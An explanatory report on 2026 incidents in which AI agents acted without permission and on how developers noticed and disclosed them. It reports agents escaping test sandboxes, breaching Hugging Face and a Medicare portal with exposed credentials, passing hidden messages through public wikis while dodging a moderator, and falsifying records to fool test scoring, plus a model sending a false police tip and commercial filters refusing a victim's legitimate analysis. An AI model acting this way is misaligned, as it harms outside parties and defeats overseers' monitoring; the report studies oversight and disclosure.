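OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it described the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident". The company said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, telling the committee, "We also should have handled our response better." According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the company also admitted to the inquiry that its initial responses "fell short".

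There are good reasons to investigate before sending an alert, since a wrong or vague warning wastes the recipient's time, and OpenAI had an enormous number of runs to search. But the four weeks did not produce a reliable account. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI presumably learned more in between. If so, it had not finished investigating when it wrote the email, and it could have sent a provisional alert in August, of the kind the EU AI Act accepts from providers.

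Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was unacceptable. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that he made the second complaint because OpenAI used a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly. Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Whether or not Altman knew of it by then, OpenAI could have contacted someone in the government directly, since its chief executive could meet the acting prime minister.

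The choice of mailbox is still easier to defend than the delay. Services Australia advertised that address for reporting security problems, and it would have been a good choice for an outside researcher who found the same flaw. An agency that invites such reports has to read them promptly, including at weekends. OpenAI could not have known that its email would go unread until a daily check of the mailbox, or that the agency would take 11 days after reading it to ask a question.

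The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures work well for malicious cyber activity but "are not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Because officials were unsure how new this incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early enough. The reviewers want technical agencies to share more information with the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

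Marles gave a more favourable summary in November, when the government had released the recommendations but was still withholding the full report. He told reporters that the report made clear how good Australia's cybersecurity protections were. That may be true of the defences against ordinary hackers, but he left out the reviewers' finding about the alert.

### What has changed since

The government set up a taskforce in September to investigate the breach and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. Later that month it ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports. The rapid review brought together the prime minister's department, the cyber coordinator, the Office of AI, ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia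 AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations.

Several of the plans aim to reduce holding time. The reviewers recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins by agents. The government plans an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't notify it rapidly of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. The company has also promised to report incidents immediately, according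 to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

OpenAI's technical changes could do more to shorten the delay in detection, which a reporting deadline would not have reduced. The company has added network restrictions, controls to block live internet access, and monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't. In October, the parliamentary committee instead proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Such experts might have pressed OpenAI to write in August, but they would have needed the same monitoring to spot the breach in June.

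The reviewers' proposal for a "failure to prevent" offence could make alerts slower. The offence would apply to a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. There are good arguments for holding developers responsible, and several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution. But a company that fears a criminal charge has a reason to have its lawyers check every sentence before it tells anyone. If Australia creates the offence, it would be sensible to give companies some credit for a prompt and candid first report.

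It is less clear whom a developer should now contact in an emergency. The reviewers asked the government to explore ways to support timely reporting and to strengthen its exchanges with AI developers, possibly through secondments. Those exchanges would give each side people to contact, but a secondee would not replace a desk staffed to receive urgent alerts. OpenAI has also appointed a taskforce of Australian experts from outside the company. Before the end of the year, they are due to propose better rules for reporting such cases.

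## How alerts moved in other 2026 cases of AI agents acting without permission

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. It had a capable security team and plenty of evidence, but for several days it didn't know whose AI had attacked it. In the Medicare case, by contrast, nobody in the Australian government saw the intrusion.

### A victim that did not know whom to call

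The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The company detected the intrusion, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected machines. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July. The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack and that it had told law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

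It did not know which model the agents ran on, or that the agents belonged to a developer testing its own models with some safeguards deliberately switched off. It assumed that an attacker had chosen to use AI for hacking, and considered either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a downloadable model with no such restrictions.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day, 17 July, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved, and neither company discovered the connection during this contact.

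On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own breach. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

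OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, but the two companies made the connection themselves.

Tracing the agents to OpenAI therefore took between four days and a week, depending on which day Hugging Face first detected them. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear when anyone there noticed it or understood what it meant. OpenAI had the stolen credentials but did not find them until it investigated a different alarm. If someone had compared the two companies' records on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the test two days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have kept the agents from reading 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

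Hugging Face also lost a possible source of help when the safety filters on commercial AI models blocked its requests to analyse the attack, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A customer that submits large volumes of real attack commands is probably either attacking someone or under attack, and an AI company's security staff would want to know in both cases. Hugging Face describes only refusals and doesn't mention any contact from such staff.

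### Telling the other affected services

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had entered one account on each of four services besides Hugging Face, using credentials already exposed on the internet. They had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read material in the other two. OpenAI added that its models had entered a few more accounts during other tests, and that it would continue to notify the services' owners directly.

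The account that agents used may belong to a service's customer rather than its owner. If a company finds that an agent has entered a customer's account, the customer needs to know which password or token to cancel. In its update, OpenAI doesn't mention contacting these customers itself, so it appears to leave that to the services.

Outsiders can't measure how quickly these alerts travelled, because OpenAI's account of the affected third parties gives dates for some of the agents' actions but not for the notices. The technical report describes what the agents did with an account at "Organization 1", which OpenAI does not name, and with a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed its own platform was not compromised. On 5 September, more than six weeks after the breach became public, OpenAI was still notifying parties that its models had affected "in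 less significant ways", according to a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The email about the Medicare portal went out five days later.

Calling the worst-affected victim first makes sense, but OpenAI could judge the other cases less significant only from records of what its agents had done. An account holder might know that a file that looked unimportant contained something sensitive, but could check only after hearing about the access.

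### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

Counting from the start of the intrusion on 11 July, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Some of its staff had known for much longer that agents were getting out of their test environments. The technical report describes three warnings:

- Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to. Agents had created the board on a server that was supposed to supply them with software.
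- On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents scanning the research network. Responders linked this to a hacking test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server and caused an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline that day.

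The third warning led OpenAI to alert an outside party quickly. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, using a different flaw.

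OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says they did not because, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May, but the information had not reached the people who could have decided to keep the tests switched off.

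The length of the detection delay therefore depends partly on what counts as noticing. It was nine days if OpenAI noticed when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. If the first employee to see an agent escape counts, OpenAI had noticed the underlying problem before the breach began. A law whose deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have the same ambiguity. An employee who saw an agent reach a forbidden website in May could not have reported a break-in that hadn't happened yet, but could have warned colleagues that the barrier didn't work.

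OpenAI may also have had something to tell Hugging Face in May. Its later investigation found that on 26 May agents had used Hugging Face users' exposed tokens to create a repository on the platform. The investigation found no evidence linking this to the July breach, and it is unclear whether the team that saw forbidden internet access in May knew about the repository. A message then would at least have given the two companies' security teams a reason to talk about OpenAI's agents.

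OpenAI has since promised an escalation procedure with severity levels. The triggers include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the warnings of May and June. The company also plans to decide who can stop a test and who coordinates notices to affected parties. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been a large improvement if someone had acted on the alert. On 27 June a monitor worked and a person responded, but the test continued. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if staff don't answer an alert, but this would not have helped on 27 June because staff did answer.

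### What the outside assessment could check

OpenAI's account of the missed warnings rests almost entirely on its own investigation, though the company brought in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. These figures give some idea of how much activity OpenAI missed before the alert on 19 July.

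Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. They experimented with falsifying their records, but mainly to fool the test's automatic scoring. An employee who had read the board that week would probably have recognised the problem. But employees saw such messages in May and June, so visibility alone was not enough.

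The researchers did not examine why those earlier warnings failed to reach the right people. Almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its own investigation. They worked at OpenAI for six days across three visits and did not see the company's report before publication.

Critics quoted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) thought these terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on the companies for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models for the work, but it acknowledges that it was aware it might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its decisions while drafting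 and editing. It stands by its conclusions and credits OpenAI with sharing more data when asked. Its report is strong evidence about the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's own account is still the only evidence about why staff let the test continue in June.

### The German wiki

In the spring, other OpenAI agents had been passing messages through DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. They seem to have been taking a timed web research test and were sharing answers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises the timeline that outside researchers pieced together. The agents began posting on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and started cleaning up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they realised the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order,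 they created backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ".

The moderator was the first person known to have noticed the problem. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Nolan. But anyone can choose such a name, and spam is so common on old websites that most moderators would delete it. There is no public record of the moderator alerting OpenAI or anyone else.

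It is unclear when OpenAI noticed. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, after visits to the wiki that the researchers linked to OpenAI. The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found the activity and shut it down. That is plausible, but the test could have ended for other reasons, and there was another burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported on 4 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". Both accounts could be true if the staff running the test stopped it in June and senior officials heard about it later.

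The researchers published their findings on 4 September, the same day as the Reuters story, and OpenAI confirmed the incident a day later. If its staff did find the activity by 22 June, OpenAI had known for about 11 weeks by then. The attribution gap, from the moderator's discovery to OpenAI's confirmation, was even longer at about three months, compared with a week or less at Hugging Face.

Even then, the people who looked after the wiki may not have received an alert. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not contacted him. Their article, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, appeared on 9 September. OpenAI might have contacted the wiki's operator, but the reporters couldn't reach the operator, and OpenAI didn't directly answer when they asked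 whether it was contacting site owners. Leitner said the operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents.

The AI Office may have heard before the public did, but the European Commission would not say when OpenAI's report arrived. After the Hugging Face breach, the Democratic US representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer their questions, according to Nolan.

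### Sites with no known developer

Within hours of the researchers' publication, volunteers began finding similar messages elsewhere by searching for phrases, usernames and strings of data that appeared on DseWiki. By 9 September, six investigators or groups had reported such finds to Reuters or online, and those Reuters interviewed agreed that there were more than 10 further sites. One researcher counted 18 and another group counted 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008 and link-shortening services run by two universities.

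Based on the investigators' evidence, Reuters attributes these messages to OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that most of the new sites had not been traced to any company because the volunteers could read the messages but couldn't see who was running the agents. Some internet addresses led to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but many other companies use it too.

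Hugging Face was able to identify the developer responsible because it had detailed records, specialists to read them and a counterpart at OpenAI who was looking at the same credentials. The teacher's wiki is unlikely to have any of these. If its owner found strange posts, they would probably delete them, which could destroy the evidence that would identify the developer. The owners of small sites like this one may learn who was responsible only if the developer searches its own records and contacts them.

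### How an internal label changed who was told

OpenAI attributed its silence about the wiki to how it had classified the activity. In its statement of 5 September, it wrote that it had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and followed the usual procedure, working with the victim and telling the public the next day. It had regarded the wiki activity as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared. The company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and described it in research publications.

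The choice between the two labels affects who hears about an incident. Security staff expect to contact a victim, preserve evidence and perhaps call the police. Researchers who find odd behaviour usually try to understand it and write it up for other researchers. The operator of a German wiki is unlikely to come across a passage about unintended internet use in the documentation for a new model.

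The same choice affects which authority receives the alert. The EU's code of practice covers security breaches, but Constantin observes that the wiki posts fit none of its categories cleanly. OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office anyway, but The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

Misclassification had also narrowed the response to the compromised server in early July, which OpenAI treated mainly as a software vulnerability. The flaw was real, and JFrog heard about it within a day. But OpenAI repaired the server without addressing the agents' efforts to get out, and they found another way. The later email about the Medicare portal also reported a vulnerability and had a similar effect. Because both events were classified this way, they went to people who could repair software but not to anyone whose job was to ask what the agents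 might do next.

OpenAI's classification of the wiki activity as "misalignment" fairly described what had gone wrong with the agents. Satter and Seetharaman write that the activity fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam, and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything. But the label was a poor guide to who needed to know, because it didn't indicate whether the agents had caused trouble for someone outside the company.

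A less innocent possible explanation is that OpenAI was trying to cover up the incident. According to Reuters, the company kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, and some investigators who wanted a wider inquiry met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Willison points out that a cover-up would have made little sense because the evidence was on public websites. But embarrassed companies don't always act sensibly, and a label that doesn't require contacting anyone is convenient during a scandal.

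Leitner's experience suggests there was a problem besides secrecy. On 9 September, he had still not heard from OpenAI, even though the incident had been public for five days and silence could no longer hide it. Legal caution might explain this, but it is at least as likely that nobody at OpenAI had the job of contacting people affected by a "misalignment" case.

Under the framework that OpenAI published a week later, safety and alignment staff review suspected misalignment. The escalation procedure in its technical report is more promising on this point because it would also involve security staff and cover notices to affected parties. Staff wouldn't have to agree on a label first if they also asked the simpler question of whether the agent had touched anything that belonged to someone else, as it had with the wiki from the first edit.

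### Anthropic's false tip and visa forms

In Anthropic's two cases, the organisations that received false information from its models apparently did not know an AI had sent it. The Philadelphia police had the false tip for about two months before Anthropic detected it. The tip would have reached them much like any other, so they had little reason to look for an AI developer behind it.

The State Department was in a similar position with the unfinished visa applications, since people often abandon online forms. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic first noticed the applications, so they can't tell whether the months before it reported them to the government were mostly due to slow detection or to waiting after it had noticed them.

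Unlike Hugging Face, neither organisation had evidence, such as a damaged server or a flood of strange posts, to prompt an investigation, so any alert had to start with Anthropic. The alert also had to reach someone who could find the tip or the forms and make sure nobody relied on them, so a general announcement about a model's unexpected behaviour would not have been enough.

### The cases compared

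In the table, detection delay and holding time refer to the developer. "Unknown" means that the public record does not establish the answer.

| Case | Who noticed first | Detection delay | Holding time | First outside recipient | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | About 9 days, though staff had seen earlier warnings | Less than a day | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI named its models five days later |
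| Other accounts used in that breach | Unknown | Up to 11 days for the Organization 1 account; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI says it notified service owners | OpenAI's update of 28 July |
| German wiki | A moderator, who saw spam | Unknown; about 4 weeks if OpenAI stopped the activity on 22 June | Unknown | Unknown; the European Commission had a report by 7 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
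| Further wikis and other sites | Unknown; outside researchers reported them first | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic, as far as is known | About 2 months | Roughly 1 to 2 weeks | Philadelphia police | Anthropic's disclosure |
| Visa applications | Anthropic, as far as is known | Unknown | Unknown | US government | Anthropic's disclosure |

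In the cases where both times are known, the developer took far longer to notice the event than to tell someone about it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within a day of finding the stolen credentials, and Anthropic disclosed the false tip in a fraction of the time it had taken to detect it. The Medicare breach fits this pattern less well, because OpenAI waited about four weeks before telling anyone. The wiki case might not fit at all, because if OpenAI did shut down the activity in June, it probably took longer to tell anyone than it had taken to notice.

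These cases are not a representative sample, so it would be wrong to calculate an average delay from them. The table includes only incidents that someone disclosed, so it may be missing the worst delays, in which a developer noticed an escape and never told anyone. It is probably also missing some of the shortest, because a leaked password may never make the news if the developer quickly warns its owner and the owner cancels it. OpenAI says it has notified several service owners privately, and some of those alerts might have been prompt.

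How people search also affects what they find. The researchers who discovered the wiki activity were looking for traces of AI agents after the Hugging Face breach, and they focused on websites that agents could write to. Public wikis keep old posts where anyone can read them, but an agent that only reads files on a private server leaves traces in records outsiders can't search. Even for public sites, Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

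Every case in the table with a known developer involves OpenAI or Anthropic. This is weak evidence that their agents misbehave more often than other developers' agents, because both companies run large numbers of agents, and journalists and governments scrutinized both unusually closely after the summer's breaches. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records and found the Medicare intrusion, which nobody else had noticed. A company that doesn't search has fewer incidents to disclose, so a simple count would make it look safer.

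## What happens when a developer sees a user misusing its AI

When a person misuses a chatbot, the developer is often the only party with evidence. Its logs contain the conversation, sometimes months before anyone gets hurt. The developer then has to decide whether to report a customer, whereas in the cases where agents acted without instructions, it had to find out what its own system had done. It might alert the police, the intended victim or rival developers whose models the same person may also be using, but privacy law limits what it can tell each of them.

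### From an automated flag to a call to the police

OpenAI described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. When a system flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules or pass the case on for a closer look. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

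OpenAI says that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user. Staff investigate a small number of cases further, using structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. The policy sets no deadline for notifying the police once staff have decided to do so.

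In 2025, a human reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. The newer policy still requires the threat to be imminent but is more flexible about what counts as evidence of that.

Anthropic's early steps are much the same. In 2025 the company said it used automated classifiers to spot violations, had staff investigate patterns, and warned or banned users. Its privacy policy that year allowed it to disclose personal data if it determined this was necessary to protect someone's health or safety. That is broader than OpenAI's test because the danger does not have to be imminent. But it only permits disclosure, whereas OpenAI says it notifies the police when a case meets its threshold, so OpenAI's policy gives police a better idea of when to expect a report.

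### Anthropic's espionage case

The sequence worked with few obvious obstacles in a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic says it detected suspicious activity in mid-September. It concluded with high confidence that a group backed by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm. They broke into a small number of the targets.

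Anthropic says it spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinating with the authorities. If so, the holding time for the first of these alerts was probably ten days at most. Anthropic did not say how many of the 30 organisations it contacted or when. It also did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out the detection delay.

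The logs did not reliably show which organisations needed a warning, because Claude had exaggerated its results to the attackers. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A developer reading such logs has to check which break-ins really happened, or it may alarm organisations that nobody has breached.

In other respects, hacking is one of the easier kinds of misuse to report. The targets' names are usually in the conversation. The developer can tell a target what to look for without identifying the user, so the warning raises few privacy problems. The target can then protect itself, for example by changing passwords, even if the police never find the attacker.

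### Threat reports as a broadcast

Anthropic told the public about the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. Developers regularly publish such threat reports, which describe how people have misused their models and how the company responded. Because it is public, a threat report can reach defenders the developer would never have thought to contact, but nobody has to acknowledge it, and the developer may never learn whether the right people read it.

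The reports are most useful to people who can recognise the same operation elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warns that malicious users seldom stick to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A ban by one company therefore leaves much of an operation intact. Other developers and social media companies can search their own systems for the accounts and websites named in a report. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can also warn each other privately under their information-sharing agreement.

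OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) explains how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a much larger Russian campaign. The campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel. Its website contained copied and misattributed academic work. Because OpenAI named the institute, a journalist could avoid quoting it and a scholar could check the site for stolen papers. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences when the report came out, so the warning probably came in time to limit its influence.

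OpenAI's October 2026 report came later in the life of the operations it described. The company had banned two groups of accounts, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Russian operators had used one group while running a sham think tank in Latin America. Iranian operators had used the other, and had published nearly 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-level scale of impact, the highest rating of any it had disrupted. Some of the Russian claims had already spread far enough to draw official denials, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). People who had believed those claims were unlikely to read a threat report. The Iranian articles had appeared in about a dozen outlets, whose editors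 could still take them down and stop accepting work from the fake journalists. With so few outlets involved, messaging the editors directly would be a more reliable way to reach them than publishing a report.

Hacking reports have a similar weakness. A company that first learned from Anthropic's November report that it had been a target in September would have found out far too late, so the direct notices mattered more. For everyone else, the report explained a new method of attack. But it did not list technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers had used, and several security researchers complained that this left defenders with little to search for in their own records. A company may have reason to withhold such details, because publishing them would show the attackers what it knows. Defenders can avoid some of this problem by sharing the details privately.

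A public warning does not help when the danger comes from one person who has not yet done anything. OpenAI could hardly publish a warning about a named customer's violent conversations, so it could realistically only contact someone privately or stay silent.

### The account that OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then killed five students and an education assistant at a secondary school before committing suicide. Another 27 people were injured. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column on the resulting lawsuits, gives these figures.

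OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier. The company gave its fullest explanation in a letter of 26 February from its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but, based on what they could see, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral.

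In the Medicare breach, OpenAI decided to send an alert but sent it late. In this case, the monitoring worked and people reviewed the result, but they decided that nobody outside the company needed to know. The police heard about the account only after the shooting. The holding time was about eight months if it began in June 2025, though nobody at OpenAI was working on an alert for most of that period.

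People disagree about how the decision was made. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees considered alerting the Canadian police but concluded that the messages did not indicate an imminent threat (summarised in Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that its safety team recommended telling the police and that management chose only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that a particular executive was involved, 정 reports. Nobody has yet proved in court how specific the conversations were, who made the decision or whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

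The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then reported the account to the police. A ban can make a later alert harder to send. If a user returns under another identity and the developer fails to connect the two accounts, its reviewers may see only the milder activity, without the history that made the first account worrying.

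OpenAI also wrote in the letter that it had worked with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, and that it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. Several months before 26 February would be before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI could have reviewed old bans and found the account before the shooting. The letter does not mention such a review. New criteria usually apply only to new cases. That is reasonable for most rules, but an old warning about violence may still be valid when the criteria change.

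### What Canada demanded

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February. Ministers were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Two days later, O'Leary's letter promised better detection of returning users and direct points of contact with the Canadian police, in addition to the new criteria. The company had created a direct channel by the time its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community in April to apologise for not alerting the police, DW reports.

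A direct contact saves time once a company has decided to refer someone. It could prevent another delay like the one in Australia, where OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox, but it would have made no difference in June 2025 because OpenAI did not want to send a referral.

In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He said Altman had told him that reassessments were already under way. The results would help show how many cases the old threshold had missed, and OpenAI could publish the totals without identifying anyone.

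The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. Chatbot services would have to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations", according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* explains that they would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds. A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. These provisions would make thresholds easier to compare and criticise, but they appear to leave much of the judgement to the companies.

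The bill is still in committee. Only one day of public testimony remained in early December, and members will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). After news reports in September that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant this bill or another one, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

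The courts may set a standard first. Victims and families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco in April, and students and staff filed 30 more in September. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. They mainly claim that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police, which no court has applied to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it handles violent conversations. A ruling that OpenAI had such a duty would probably push other developers to refer more users to the police, whatever their published policies say.

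### What privacy law allows a company to send

Privacy laws generally make an exception for emergencies. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, allows a company to disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The US Stored Communications Act has a similar exception for a danger of death or serious injury. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far that duty extends to private conversations with a chatbot.

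In the letter, O'Leary cites users' privacy as a reason for care but does not claim that the law prevented OpenAI from calling the police in June 2025. The company did not call because of its own threshold for reporting. The law would constrain a company more if it wanted to report people who seem dangerous but show no sign of acting soon, because exceptions written for emergencies may not cover them.

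The Korean column explains that a company could face legal claims under South Korean law whether it reports a user or stays silent. If it says nothing and someone dies, the victims may accuse it of negligence. If it hands over a conversation and the danger turns out not to have been urgent, the user may accuse it of breaking privacy law. The column adds that a company that screens conversations may face more responsibility than one that never looks. That would be a bad incentive, because a developer could reduce its legal risk by monitoring less. The column proposes that companies decide in advance who makes the decision and on what criteria, then keep a record that nobody can alter later. Such a record would have settled much of the present dispute about who decided what at OpenAI.

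A law that required referrals would also raise the issue of unreasonable search. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. Volunteering a tip is different from searching customers' conversations on the state's orders, so compulsory referral might need tighter limits than voluntary referral.

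### How many people OpenAI reports

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. This is one of the few public figures on how often a chatbot company reports its users for possible violence. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether the changes after Tumbler Ridge led to more referrals.

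OpenAI's other published figures at least give a sense of scale.

| Type of contact | Period | Number | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | July to September 2026 | More than 200 | Police or other authorities |
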